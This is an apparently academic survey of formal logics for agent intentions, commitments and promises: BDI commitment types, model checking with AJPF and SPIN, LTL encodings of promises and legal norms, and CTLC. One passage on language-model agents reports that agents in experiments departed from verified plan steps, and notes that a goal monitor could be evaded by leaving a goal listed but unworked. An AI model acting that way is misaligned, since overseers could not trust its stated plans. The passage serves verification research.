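Requiring A to believe that p is still false causes trouble with repeated actions. A courier who has just rung the doorbell believes they have done so, so they cannot have a persistent goal of having just rung it, and cannot intend to ring it again. Munindar Singh raised this objection in 1992. In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007), Creel, Menzel and Ioerger answer it by tying each intended action to a particular outcome. A lumberjack can intend a second chop because it should cut deeper than the first.

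### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic notion instead of defining it through goals. They describe three kinds of commitment, which differ only in what releases the agent from the commitment. In the table, I is short for Int(AF delivered), which means that agent A intends the parcel to be delivered in every possible future. Within the formulas, A and E are the CTL operators for all futures and some future.

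| Commitment | Formula | What releases the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | I → A(I W Bel(delivered)) | It believes that it has delivered the parcel. |
| Single-minded | I → A(I W (Bel(delivered) ∨ ¬Bel(EF delivered))) | It believes that it has delivered the parcel, or no longer believes that it can. |
| Open-minded | I → A(I W (Bel(delivered) ∨ ¬Goal(EF delivered))) | It believes that it has delivered the parcel, or no longer has delivery as a goal. |

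Rao and Georgeff say that Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent corresponds to a single-minded one whose beliefs are true. The match is not exact when the agent is in doubt. Suppose A hears a rumour that the road is closed and becomes unsure whether delivery is possible. A single-minded courier may then give up, because it no longer believes that delivery is possible. With a persistent goal, A may give up only if it believes that delivery will never happen.

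### Not dropped early, and eventually released

Like every "until", "kept until released" combines a safety part and a liveness part. If each state records what A believes and intends, the formulas in the table express safety properties, because a prefix is bad once A has dropped the intention without a release. The formulas allow A to keep the intention forever.

Rao and Georgeff add the liveness part as a separate axiom, I → AF ¬I, which rules out endless deferral. Together with any of the three formulas, it implies that a release eventually comes, because A must drop the intention at some point and may not do so before a release. As first stated, the axiom applies to every intention, including one to keep the dock clear permanently. If that is unwanted, they suggest restricting the axiom to intentions to act.

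Now suppose the only road to the customer closes permanently while A is on its way, and A is never wrong about whether it has delivered the parcel. The last row of the table shows a variation of this scenario for comparison.

| Situation | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A learns that the road is closed. | never released | released | released, because a goal must seem possible |
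| A never learns of it. | never released | never released, if A goes on believing it can deliver | released only if A gives up the goal for another reason |
| The road is open, but A no longer wants to deliver. | must carry on | must carry on | released |

When A is never released, it can satisfy the safety part by keeping the intention forever, but the liveness part fails. In the last row, a blind or single-minded courier violates the safety part the moment it gives up. Single-minded commitment handles the closed road sensibly only if A learns that the road is closed.

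Rao and Georgeff's full set of axioms requires an agent to believe that whatever it intends is possible. The blind courier must keep its intention until it believes that it has delivered the parcel, so until then it must also believe that it can, even if road signs indicate otherwise. The axiom against endless deferral requires it to drop the intention eventually, so it must at some point come to believe that it has delivered the parcel. If the road is closed for good, the courier will falsely believe first that it can deliver the parcel and later that it has.

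### What the courier believes and what is true

All these conditions concern A's beliefs, so A can keep its commitment and still fail. If A leaves the parcel at the wrong house but believes it has delivered it, A is free to stop. Rao and Georgeff's first theorem therefore shows only that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. They assume that the agent's beliefs are true in order to conclude that it does succeed, and they concede that real agents often cannot meet this assumption.

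Beliefs are also private, which causes trouble when agents share a goal. Levesque and colleagues describe a convoy in which one driver leads another home. If the leader realizes that he doesn't know the way, he must drop the goal, and his individual commitment doesn't stop him from speeding off and leaving the other driver puzzled. In their definition of joint commitment, an agent that privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible acquires the goal of making this known to both. They assume that the agents can always do this, a strong assumption if messages can get lost.

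### Persistence without success

Cohen and Levesque proved a theorem that seems to lead from commitment to success. As Creel (2005), in his thesis *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restates it, p eventually comes true if an agent has p as a persistent goal, is always right when it believes p, and does not come to believe p impossible before dropping the goal. The proof is short:

1. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent keeps a goal forever, so the agent eventually drops this one.
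2. It may drop the goal only after believing that p is true or that p never will be.
3. The theorem's conditions exclude the second belief, so the agent comes to believe that p is true.
4. The agent is right about this, so p is true.

In Singh's counterexample, an agent has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then Germany's chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. The agent never comes to believe that this is impossible, and is never wrong about whether it has happened. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even though nothing in the argument requires him or the agent to do anything.

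The fault is in the first step, which assumes that no agent keeps a goal forever. Combined with a strict rule about when agents may drop goals, this assumption constrains the world as well as the agents' psychology. The theorem therefore assumes the liveness property it was supposed to establish. Singh also complained that the theory has no fairness assumption to ensure that repeated attempts eventually succeed.

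Rao and Georgeff noticed a similar weakness in their first two theorems, which hold whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. Their third theorem concerns a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its belief in eventual success while performing them. They consider this reasonable in a world free of surprises, which would exclude a road closure.

Creel and colleagues add the assumption that a committed agent eventually forms a plan and believes it is about to carry the plan out successfully, unless it first comes to believe the goal is impossible. This rules out procrastination. The goal then comes about if the agent is right about its plan, so the assumption about ability and opportunity remains, but it is now explicit. For the courier, we would have to assume that A keeps trying and that the road is open at some time when it tries, since A cannot succeed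 while the road is closed, however committed it is.

### Room to reconsider

An agent wastes time on hopeless goals if it never reconsiders them, but gets nothing done if it reconsiders constantly. The release condition therefore has to specify in advance which reasons justify dropping a goal. If it lists too few, the agent counts as uncommitted even when it drops the goal for a good reason, such as taking an injured person to hospital, and if it lists too many, hardly any behaviour violates the commitment.

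Open-minded commitment comes close to the second problem. A chooses its own goals, so it can release itself by ceasing to want the delivery. Under the formula, A still cannot drop the intention while keeping the goal. Rao and Georgeff find it more interesting to combine open-minded commitment to ends with single-minded commitment to the chosen means. Such a courier may decide not to deliver, but as long as it is delivering, it does not keep switching routes.

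Levesque and colleagues say in a footnote that a better solution than their own escape clause would be to give agents priorities that change over time, so that a more important goal can displace a less important one. That seems right, but the conditions for release would then depend on goals the agent doesn't have yet, so nobody could list them all when the commitment begins. Irrevocable strategies in ATL need no release conditions because they bind the agent forever. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), later formal work has made theories of intention easier to use without challenging the core idea of persistent goals.

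### Checking programs with explicit beliefs and intentions

A model checker can test such formulas if an agent's program stores its beliefs and intentions as data, which languages such as AgentSpeak and Gwendolen allow. The first significant work on AgentSpeak translated programs into the input language of SPIN. Yang and Holvoet (2024) object in *Model Checking of vGOAL* that this approach verifies an abstract version of the system, not the program that will run.

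The model checker AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) runs every possible execution of the agent program itself. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains that AJPF reads the agent's stored beliefs, goals and intentions directly. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) sets out AJPF's property language, which is LTL with added operators for beliefs, goals, intentions, actions and perceptions. A typical property, from *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), is that a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal location.

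Blind commitment is easy to write in this language. Single-minded commitment is harder, because the belief operator applies only to simple facts, such as "delivered", and not to temporal formulas, such as "delivery is still possible". So the programmer has to store a separate belief, such as "the road is closed", and make sure the program updates it. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, but a program may store "the road is closed" without deriving that the parcel can't get through.

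A single-minded courier program might have five states:

| State | Does A intend to deliver? | What does A believe? | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | nothing relevant yet | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | yes | delivered | 4 |
| 3 | yes | road closed | 5 |
| 4 | no | delivered | 4 |
| 5 | no | road closed | 5 |

The safety part holds, because A loses its intention only in states 4 and 5, after a release. The liveness part fails, and the counterexample is a lasso that stays in state 1 forever because A never gets any news. If we assume that A eventually perceives either the delivery or the closure, the liveness part holds too. For a blind courier, state 3 would lead only back to itself, so the liveness part would fail even with this assumption.

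Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, recommend stating such assumptions openly. They use AJPF to check the agent under every combination of perceptions, without a detailed model of the real world, and add hypotheses about the environment afterwards. They replace the safety property G ¬bad with G Bel(¬bad), and the liveness property F good with F Bel(good). The guarantees then cover the agent's decisions but not the effects of those decisions on the world. This is reasonable when someone else has verified the sensors and motors, but a courier with a broken sensor could pass every check.

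Exhaustive checking of real programs is slow. Yang and Holvoet cite a property that SPIN verified in 65 seconds and AJPF verified in nine hours, about 500 times as long. In a later comparison of AJPF, SPIN and the probabilistic model checker PRISM, the most complicated case study had only 408 states, fewer than many textbook examples. Yang and Holvoet's method automatically generates a model from the agent program and passes it to faster checkers. They tried it on a logistics system with three mobile robots.

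Theorem provers can also verify an agent's commitment. *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2010) encodes a proof that a vacuum-cleaner agent is blindly committed. But any check made in advance covers only the program as it is at that time. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) argues that this is not enough for agents that learn new rules or adopt new objectives, and proposes that they also check themselves as they run.

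### Why language-model agents are harder

A language model has no list of beliefs or intentions for a checker to read. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) suggests treating the agent's memory and its record of the world as its beliefs, and its active plans and tool calls as its intentions. A checker could then evaluate Bel(delivered) by looking for "delivered" in that memory or record.

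A stored intention in a Gwendolen program helps determine the next action, but a language-model agent reads its written plan only as more text and may not act on it. The agents in the TraceFix experiments sometimes departed from the verified steps in their prompts. If a plan stays in the notes after the agent has turned to something else, the formula "the intention is kept" is still true of the notes. Beliefs have the same problem, since an agent may write that a road is closed and then plan a route along it.

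Developers can make part of this explicit by keeping the list of goals in ordinary code and letting the agent drop a goal only through a tool call that gives a reason. A monitor could then enforce the safety part for the list by blocking any such call without an accepted reason. The monitor could not verify whether the agent had checked the road before reporting it closed, and the agent could still leave the delivery on the list and never work on it.

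## Why is a promise between agents hard to write as a temporal formula?

If courier A tells a customer "once you pay, I will deliver your parcel", A takes on a social commitment. Promises like this should be easier to express in temporal logic than goal commitments, because a goal commitment ends when A's beliefs or wishes change, while a promise ends through events that others can usually see, such as a delivery or a message from the customer. Even so, the obvious formula, the delivery requirement G(paid → F delivered), does not match the promise on several very short runs.

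### The parts and the life of a promise

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) gives a commitment four parts: a debtor, who makes the promise; a creditor, who receives it; a result the debtor must bring about; and a context group, such as the marketplace where the two met, which settles their disputes. Many promises also depend on a condition. *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (Singh, 2008) makes the conditional promise the basic form and treats an unconditional promise as one whose condition is always true. Without the context group, A's promise is written C(A, customer, paid, delivered).

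The stages in the table combine the operations in Singh's 1999 paper with the life cycle that *Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) uses for its commitment language.

| Stage | What has happened to A's promise |
|---|---|
| Created | A has made the offer. |
| Detached | The customer has paid, so A now owes the delivery unconditionally. |
| Discharged | The parcel has arrived. |
| Expired | The customer did not pay while the offer lasted. |
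| Violated | The customer has paid, but the parcel has not arrived and can no longer arrive in time. |
| Cancelled | A has withdrawn the promise. |
| Released | The customer or the marketplace has let A off. |
| Delegated | Courier B has taken A's place as debtor. |
| Assigned | The customer has passed the claim on to a neighbour. |

Singh considers the rules for revoking a promise to be as important as the conditions for keeping it. Whether A has kept the promise depends on the world, not on what anyone believes, although a promise can be about beliefs. In Singh's example, promising to make the sky green is different from promising to make it appear green to the creditor.

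### Seven short runs

In the table, "paid" and "delivered" are events, each true only in the state where it happens. Nothing relevant happens after the last event listed.

| Events after A's promise | G(paid → F delivered) | The promise |
|---|---|---|
| The customer pays, A delivers. | true | kept |
| The customer pays. | false | not kept, but no prefix shows it |
| A refuses the customer's money. | true | never falls due |
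| The customer places and pays for two orders, A delivers one parcel. | true | kept once, broken once |
| A delivers, the customer pays. | false | kept |
| The customer pays, then releases A. | false | no longer binding |
| The customer pays, then locks the gate. | false | not kept, through the customer's fault |

The formula and the promise agree without qualification only on the first run. The formula can be repaired for most of the other runs, but each repair needs information that the original lacks.

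### Who sets the deadline?

The second run needs a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property that a monitor can check. Temporal logic can express any deadline, but the parties have to choose it. In one of Chopra and Singh's examples, a merchant gives a quote that allows the customer ten days to pay, and promises to ship within five days of payment.

Kafalı and Torroni (2018), in *COMODO*, distinguish absolute deadlines from relative ones. In their example of an absolute deadline, Amazon promises that a customer who pays by noon will have the parcel by noon the next day. Their example of a relative deadline is a bank's promise to verify a payment within three days of the customer making it.

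A relative deadline can also fail to arrive. If A promises delivery within five days of customs clearance, and customs never clears the parcel, the five days never begin. Chopra and Singh call a promise finitely violable if, once its condition is met, it is always possible to tell within a finite time whether the debtor has kept it. They prove that a promise is finitely violable if every deadline on its result is finite and counts from the moment the promise was created or detached. The customs deadline fails this test, and a program can detect that from the wording alone.

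### A promise that never falls due

If A refuses the customer's money, "paid" is never true, so the implication holds even if A never does what it promised. Tracking the promise's life cycle hardly helps, because A's offer expires just as it would if the customer had lost interest.

The repair is a second requirement, that A accept payment while the offer lasts:

G(offer open ∧ customer tenders payment → X paid).

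ATL can express a more general version, in which, while the offer is open, the customer can bring about payment whatever A does. In both versions A has made two promises, though the customer may have heard only one.

A promise is hard to write as an implication because an implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, but a false condition alone does not create a promise. Singh rejects any rule that would derive a promise this way. Suppose the customer does not belong to A's loyalty club. The implication "if the customer belongs to the club, A will deliver" is then true, but A has promised club members nothing. "If the light is on, the light will be on" is also a true implication, but Singh does not count it as a promise because it requires nothing of the debtor.

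### One parcel for two payments

The formula accepts one delivery for two payments because each payment does have a delivery after it. Numbering the orders solves this:

G(paid₁ → F delivered₁) ∧ G(paid₂ → F delivered₂).

Numbers also solve the problem of early delivery. We can let delivered₁ stay true forever once the first parcel has arrived, so if the payment for that parcel comes later, the promise has already been kept. Without numbers this would be a mistake, since a single delivery would keep the promise for every payment A ever received.

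The numbers are essential if there is no limit on how many paid orders can be waiting at once. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, and no such automaton can check that there are enough deliveries for all the payments. Suppose one could. It would accept any number of payments followed by the same number of deliveries. Since it has finitely many nodes, two of these accepting runs, say those for 2 and 5 payments, must reach the same node after their last payment. The automaton would then wrongly accept five payments followed by two deliveries.

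Even with numbers, LTL needs a separate formula for each order. A language with variables can say "for every order" once, but the wording is easy to get wrong, as a series of examples from Chopra and Singh shows:

- "For every price and every item, if the customer pays the price, the merchant delivers the item" obliges the merchant to deliver every item there is after a single payment.
- "For every price there is some item" lets the merchant deliver anything at all.
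- If the payment names both the price and the item, the customer decides both, and the merchant has promised to sell whatever the customer wants at whatever price.
- If the merchant's offer names the price and the item, and the payment and delivery refer to that offer, the promise means what it should.

Chopra and Singh identify a promise by the order or payment it concerns. Earlier work numbered the promises themselves, which is simpler, but Chopra and Singh object that this gets in the way of reasoning. A promise to send the goods and a promise to send the warranty together amount to a promise to send both, yet the three look unrelated if each has its own arbitrary number. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) adds that the details that identify a promise must not change during its life. Otherwise A could, for example, swap the item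 after the customer has paid.

### Release, withdrawal and delegation

When the customer releases A, the formula should stop asking for a delivery. For order 1, this gives

G(paid₁ → F(delivered₁ ∨ released₁)).

Adding "or cancelled" in the same way would let A escape at will, much as an open-minded agent can drop a goal by ceasing to want it. Singh handles withdrawal with a policy for each promise. One policy never allows it, another always does, and a third might let A withdraw only if the customer first cancels a related promise, such as a promise to be at home. In the life cycle in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a debtor who cancels before the condition is met ends the promise without violating it, but cancelling afterwards is a violation. This rule suits most sales, and under it the formula should leave out "cancelled".

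Delegation is harder to repair, because the formula does not specify who delivers. This is harmless as long as the parcel arrives, since Singh's promises concern results and the customer may not care who brings it. The difficulty arises when A passes the job to B and B never delivers. In what Kafalı and Torroni call explicit delegation, B promises the customer the delivery and A's promise ends, so only B has broken a promise. In implicit delegation, B makes its promise to A, and A still owes the customer the parcel, so both have broken promises. The formula is false in both cases and does not distinguish between them. In the lecture slides *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh (2019) takes a third position, in which B replaces A as debtor but A "remains ultimately responsible".

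A promise can also fail even when the subcontractor keeps its own promise. In Kafalı and Torroni's example, Amazon owes the customer a parcel between hours 12 and 36, and UPS promises Amazon that it will deliver the parcel between hours 31 and 45. If the parcel arrives at hour 40, UPS has kept its promise, but Amazon is late.

### Whose fault is it?

On the last run in the table, A doesn't deliver because the customer has locked the gate. We can add this excuse to the others, together with a deadline. Writing F≤5 for "within five days", the repaired formula for order i is

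G(paidᵢ → F≤5(deliveredᵢ ∨ releasedᵢ ∨ obstructedᵢ)).

With the separate requirement to accept payment, this gives a sensible answer on all seven runs, but it is still crude. If the customer locks the gate for an hour on the first day, A is permanently excused, even though it could have come back on the second. The list of excuses also has to be complete before the promise begins, which was already a problem for goals.

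The formula also doesn't specify who is responsible when it is violated. Suppose the gate must open before the delivery. If A climbs over the closed gate to deliver, the delivery breaks the rule, but the rule does not settle whether the customer had to open the gate or A had to wait. *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) proposes putting such rules inside commitments. If A promises the customer "no delivery before the gate opens", A is liable for climbing over it. If the customer promises A "the gate will open before noon", the customer is liable if the gate is still closed at noon. The temporal content can still be an ordinary formula, but the debtor and creditor are specified separately.

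Sometimes an agent is excused from one promise because it has to keep another. *Coco*, by Ajmeri, Jiang and colleagues, gives the example of Bob, who is committed to his employer to be at work during working hours and to society to get prompt medical care for Alice, a child in his charge. If Alice falls ill during working hours, Bob cannot keep both commitments. If a rule gives priority to caring for a sick child, Bob misses work but is not counted as violating his commitment to his employer. Coco applies such rules only when a conflict arises, so nobody has to foresee every conflict. If no rule ranks the two commitments, Coco finds more than one acceptable answer, and the conflict stays unresolved.

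Finally, someone has to decide whether "delivered" is true. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report of completion discharges the commitment only after the creditor, the agent that delegated the task, has verified the evidence. Weak evidence is not itself a violation, since the debtor may just have more work to do. Verification guards against a courier that wrongly believes it has delivered, but the creditor could leave the commitment open by never checking.

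### A promise can exist and be broken

There are two simple ways to use a formula such as the repaired one, and neither represents the promise itself.

The modeller can impose the formula on the model by removing every run on which it fails. A then has no way to break its promise, so the model cannot show what would happen if it did. Or the modeller can keep all the runs and use a model checker to test whether the formula holds. The model now includes runs on which A fails to deliver, but it would be the same if A had never promised anything. The promise exists only in the formula given to the checker, so the customer in the model cannot release A from it, pass it on or complain about it.

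The remaining option is to record the promise in the state. A variable owedᵢ might become true when the customer pays and false when the parcel arrives or the customer releases A. If the deadline passes while owedᵢ is true, brokenᵢ becomes true. All promises are kept if the invariant G ¬brokenᵢ holds for every order, and the other agents can react to a broken promise. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, take a similar approach to norms, rules that oblige or forbid. A norm comes into force when its condition becomes true and stays in force until a deadline, and an agent that violates it receives a sanction.

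This can change what "safety" means. As Ajmeri and colleagues describe the approach, a system is safe if no agent can reach an undesirable state without incurring a sanction. By that definition, a system may be safe even if its couriers break every promise, provided they pay every fine.

Agreements often provide for a breach. In Cupid, a merchant can add a second promise that applies if the first is violated, such as a promise to refund 110 percent of the payment within nine days if the goods do not ship on time. Writing this as "delivered or refunded" would make a refund as good as a delivery, but the merchant promised to ship, and the refund only makes up for not doing so. Whether LTL can represent this difference became the subject of a dispute about law.

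### A privacy law in LTL

Legal duties are closely related to promises. Singh treats what an agent ought to do as a commitment that the agent owes to the whole group and cannot cancel.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL might not be suitable for such duties. Norms differ from other constraints, Governatori says, in that "violations do not result in inconsistencies". An agent can break a norm while the norm remains in force, and it can sometimes make amends. The argument rests on an invented privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

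1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court's authorization.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it makes up for collecting it.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information. (The act defines the two kinds so that they do not overlap.)

Suppose an agency without authorization collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes up for breaking section 1. But the agency never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was also illegal, and nothing has made up for that. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all agreed.

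Governatori writes the act's prohibitions in LTL using G, since something forbidden must never happen. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, usually defines "permitted" as "not forbidden". The negation of "never" is "at some time", so permission becomes F.

Compensation needs more care. The direct translation, "if personal information is never collected and it is collected, then …", has a condition that cannot be true. Governatori therefore introduces an operator, ⊗. The formula p ⊗ q is true if p always holds, or if p fails at some moment and q holds then or later. The act becomes four formulas:

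| Formula | What Governatori wants it to express | What it means in LTL |
|---|---|---|
| ¬authorized → (¬personal ⊗ destroyed) | Unauthorized collection is forbidden, and destruction makes up for it. | Without authorization, the agency never collects personal information, or it does and a destruction follows. |
| authorized → F personal | Authorization permits collecting personal information. | With authorization, the agency *will* collect personal information. |
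| G ¬personal → G ¬medical | If personal information is off limits, so is medical information. | If the agency never collects personal information, it never collects medical information. |
| F personal → F medical | If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information. | If the agency will collect personal information, it will collect medical information. |

All four formulas are true of the agency's run. The first holds because destruction follows the illegal collection, and the second because authorization never occurs. The third holds because the agency did collect personal information, which makes the formula's condition false, and the fourth because the agency collected both kinds. The formalization therefore classifies the agency as compliant, although it broke the law.

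### The reply

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, answer that the translation is wrong, because "permitted" does not mean "will eventually happen". The last column of the table shows how much the two differ. For instance, under the second formula, an agency that obtains authorization and never uses it breaks the law.

They then give LTL formulas, slightly simplified here, that sort every run into one of three classes:

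| Class | Formula |
|---|---|
| Compliant | G(authorized ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬authorized ∧ personal) ∧ G(¬authorized ∧ personal → F destroyed) ∧ G(¬authorized → ¬medical) |
| Violating | F(¬authorized ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed))) |

A run is compliant if the agency collects nothing without authorization. It is weakly compliant if the agency illegally collects personal information at least once, destroys it every time, and never illegally collects medical information. All other runs are violating. The agency in the example collected medical information without authorization, so its run is violating, as the lawyers said. If it had collected only personal information, the run would be weakly compliant. Using three formulas also distinguishes obeying the law from making up for a breach, which a single formula would not do.

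The reply refutes the claim that LTL cannot describe which runs obey this law, but Governatori was careful not to claim quite that much. He concludes only that one particular formalization fails. He adds that one could always work out which runs are legal and then write formulas to match, but dismisses this as useless because people would already have done the legal reasoning, and checking the formulas against those runs would always succeed.

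The second half of this objection does not apply to the formulas of Alechina and colleagues. They come from the text of the act, not from a particular system, so a model checker can run them on any agency's procedures and may well find a violation. The first half has more force, because Section 3 refers to what is *permitted* but the formulas do not use the word. Someone worked out that permission depends on the court alone and wrote "authorized" instead. If the legislature later lets patients consent to collection, someone must redo that reasoning and change all three formulas. Defining "permitted" as a term would confine the change to one place, but a person would still have to work out the new definition.

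Governatori also anticipated the complaint about F and agreed that it represents permission poorly, but argued that F is the natural choice if permission is the absence of a prohibition, and that LTL cannot express permission at all without it. Looking for a temporal operator seems to be the wrong approach. Whether an agency *may* collect information does not depend on whether it ever does, so no temporal operator applied to the act of collecting can express the permission. The permission can instead be expressed as a fact recorded in the state, such as "authorized".

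The case against LTL in particular is also weaker than the title of Governatori's paper suggests, since Governatori notes that the paradox arises in standard deontic logic too. That logic treats something as permitted if it happens in at least one legal state. If compensation makes the state after a violation legal again, the violation itself appears permitted.

The formulas in the reply have the same gaps as the courier example. "F destroyed" sets no time limit, so an agency that keeps illegally collected data for decades has not yet violated it. Alechina and colleagues note in a footnote that in real life there would be a limit. They also suggest replacing "destroyed" with "not read until destroyed", which would catch an agency as soon as it reads the data. A single destruction also makes up for any number of earlier collections, just as one parcel was enough for two payments. Numbering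 the records would solve this if the number of records is fixed.

### Later work on compensation and permission

The reply did not end the dispute. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) sides with the critics, describing LTL as ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less suitable for legal and ethical norms, partly because people make mistakes when they translate a whole system of norms by hand. Still, *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a systematic review, finds that LTL seems to be the most popular language for compliance rules, while the debate over whether it is appropriate continues.

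*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) gives a general construction for compensation, so that nobody has to devise new formulas for each law. It deals with finite runs and extends LTL with regular expressions, which describe patterns of events. In the extended logic, a formula can state that another formula is permanently violated, which corresponds to a monitor's verdict of "false". In one example, a participant at an event may not both take a ticket and cancel the registration. Anyone who does both permanently violates this rule and must return the ticket.

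The simplest version of the construction is "if the rule is permanently violated, the compensation happens". De Giacomo and colleagues point out that a compensation made *before* the violation would satisfy this, so they also give a version in which the compensation must come afterwards. The construction still depends on deadlines, because a promise to deliver "eventually" would not trigger a refund while the run could continue.

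The same technique detects conflicts early. Suppose another rule requires anyone who pays to take a ticket later. A participant who pays and then cancels has not yet broken either rule, but can no longer obey both. The monitor reports this as soon as the participant cancels, and another formula can specify which rule takes priority.

*Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) makes obligations, prohibitions and permissions part of the state. An agent can then be outside while obliged to stay in quarantine, and this counts as a violation, not a contradiction. Permission is explicit evidence that something is not forbidden, so an agent need not use it. The logic can also express fines for leaving quarantine, exceptions for emergencies and obligations that are cancelled when a lockdown ends.

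Soldà and colleagues represent a lasting obligation with a marker in the state, which keeps the obligation in force from one moment to the next until the agent fulfils it, the deadline passes or another rule cancels it. They avoid treating it as an obligation to make a temporal formula true, because an obligation to pay by January would then imply obligations to pay by February, by March and so on. A single missed payment could violate many obligations that nobody stated, and counting violations would become impossible.

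Deciding whether a set of rules in the full logic is consistent can take exponential space, but a restricted version that covers all the paper's examples translates into LTL formulas of polynomial size. This supports both sides of the dispute to some extent. LTL can do the checking, but people write the norms in a language with words for "obligatory" and "permitted", and a program translates them. The logic so far covers only a single agent, so its obligations have no creditor who could release the agent or pass the claim to someone else.

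## Which methods check promises and agent protocols, and how well do they work?

The simplest way to check promises is to record each one in state variables, such as owedᵢ and brokenᵢ, and run an ordinary model checker. Several groups have done this with SPIN, NuSMV and MCMAS. El Menshawy, Bentahar and colleagues object in *On the Verification of Social Commitments and Time* (2011) that this does not verify what a commitment means, because the modeller decides when the variable is true and the logic treats it like any other variable. They therefore made commitment an operator of the logic itself. Some researchers have instead kept the variables and added probabilities, while others have left promises out and specified only the information that agents must exchange.

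### A logic with a commitment operator

El Menshawy and colleagues introduced CTLC, a logic that extends CTL with commitments. The formula C(A, customer, p) means that A is committed to the customer to bring about p. The operators Fu and Vi mean that a commitment is fulfilled or violated, respectively.

Like the knowledge operator, C depends on a relation between states of an interpreted system. A state w′ is accessible from w if there is an intermediate state w″, different from w, such that:

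- the debtor's local state is the same in w, w″ and w′, and
- the creditor's local state is the same in w″ and w′.

The commitment holds in w if at least one state is accessible from w and p is true in every accessible state. It is fulfilled when the system reaches one of those states.

This is very close to saying that A knows p. The intermediate state can be w′ itself, so every state other than w in which A has the same local state is accessible from w. The creditor affects only whether w is accessible from itself. El Menshawy and colleagues use this similarity to reduce checking commitments to checking knowledge.

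In the courier example, suppose each courier's local state records only its own situation, and the system is in (docked, idle). The only other reachable state in which A is docked is (docked, waiting), so that is the only accessible state. The formula "A is committed to B that B is waiting" is therefore true, although A has promised nothing. If B then starts waiting, A has fulfilled the commitment without doing anything.

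### A promise or a channel?

*Communicative Commitments* (Bentahar, El-Menshawy and colleagues, 2012) changed the accessibility relation because the first version involved no communication. In the new version, two agents communicate through a shared variable. A state s′ is accessible from s if the system can get from s to s′, the debtor's local state is the same in both, the creditor's copy of the shared variable in s′ matches the debtor's copy in s, and the creditor's other variables are unchanged. These conditions represent the debtor sending something and the creditor receiving it.

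This makes the creditor matter, but the semantics still describes a channel more than a promise. Bentahar and colleagues say that the shared variables are unrelated to the content of the commitment, so A can be committed to deliver even if the message doesn't mention a delivery. They also offer another reading of the operator, "i is conveying information", which fits the definition better.

Both versions have trouble with an ordinary delivery. The debtor's local state must be the same in all accessible states. If A keeps an accurate record of whether it has handed over the parcel, then while A has the parcel, it also has it in every accessible state. The formula C(A, customer, delivered) is therefore false until A delivers the parcel. The modeller can write the content as AF delivered instead, but A then fulfils the commitment while it still has the parcel.

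The 2012 version also assumes that some state is always accessible and that accessible states are reachable, so whenever a commitment holds, A can fulfil it in some future. A courier who promises to deliver to an address that doesn't exist has made no commitment in this logic. A can't be committed to the same customer both to deliver and not to deliver, although people do make contradictory promises.

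Violation is no longer an operator in the 2012 version. A commitment to p can be violated if

EF(C(A, customer, p) ∧ EG ¬Fu(C(A, customer, p))),

which means that in some possible future the commitment holds and A may then never fulfil it. The formula sets no deadline, and it describes what could happen from the initial state. It does not mark the moment of a breach, which is what a refund rule would need.

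### What checking costs

CTLC's new operators do not make checking harder in theory than it is for CTL. Bentahar and colleagues prove that checking CTLC is P-complete in the size of an explicit model and the length of the formula, so it takes polynomial time. It is PSPACE-complete in the size of the agents' separate descriptions, as it is for CTL.

The 2011 version was added directly to MCMAS and tested on NetBill, a protocol for selling cheap digital goods. The merchant sends the goods in encrypted form and withholds the key until the customer has sent a payment order. The model leaves out the banks. These were two of the formulas:

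| Kind | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AG ¬(pay ∧ ¬C(merchant, customer, receipt)) | Whenever the customer has paid, the merchant is committed to send a receipt. |
| Liveness | AG(request → AF C(merchant, customer, goods)) | After any request for a quote, the merchant eventually commits to deliver. |

Both formulas concern whether the merchant makes a promise, not whether it keeps one. The liveness formula should fail in a shop where customers may turn down a quote, since the merchant is supposed to commit only after the customer accepts. It held in every test, so either customers in the model can never decline or the operator can be true without an acceptance. A formula expressing that the customer can violate the commitment to pay also held.

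| Customers and merchants | Reachable states | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 10 | 8.6 MB | under 0.01 s |
| 5 of each | 11,545 | 16.9 MB | 1 s |
| 8 of each | 6.0 million | 56.3 MB | 29 s |
| 9 of each | 52.6 million | 94.4 MB | 426 s |
| 10 of each | 460 million | 153.0 MB | 1,128 s |

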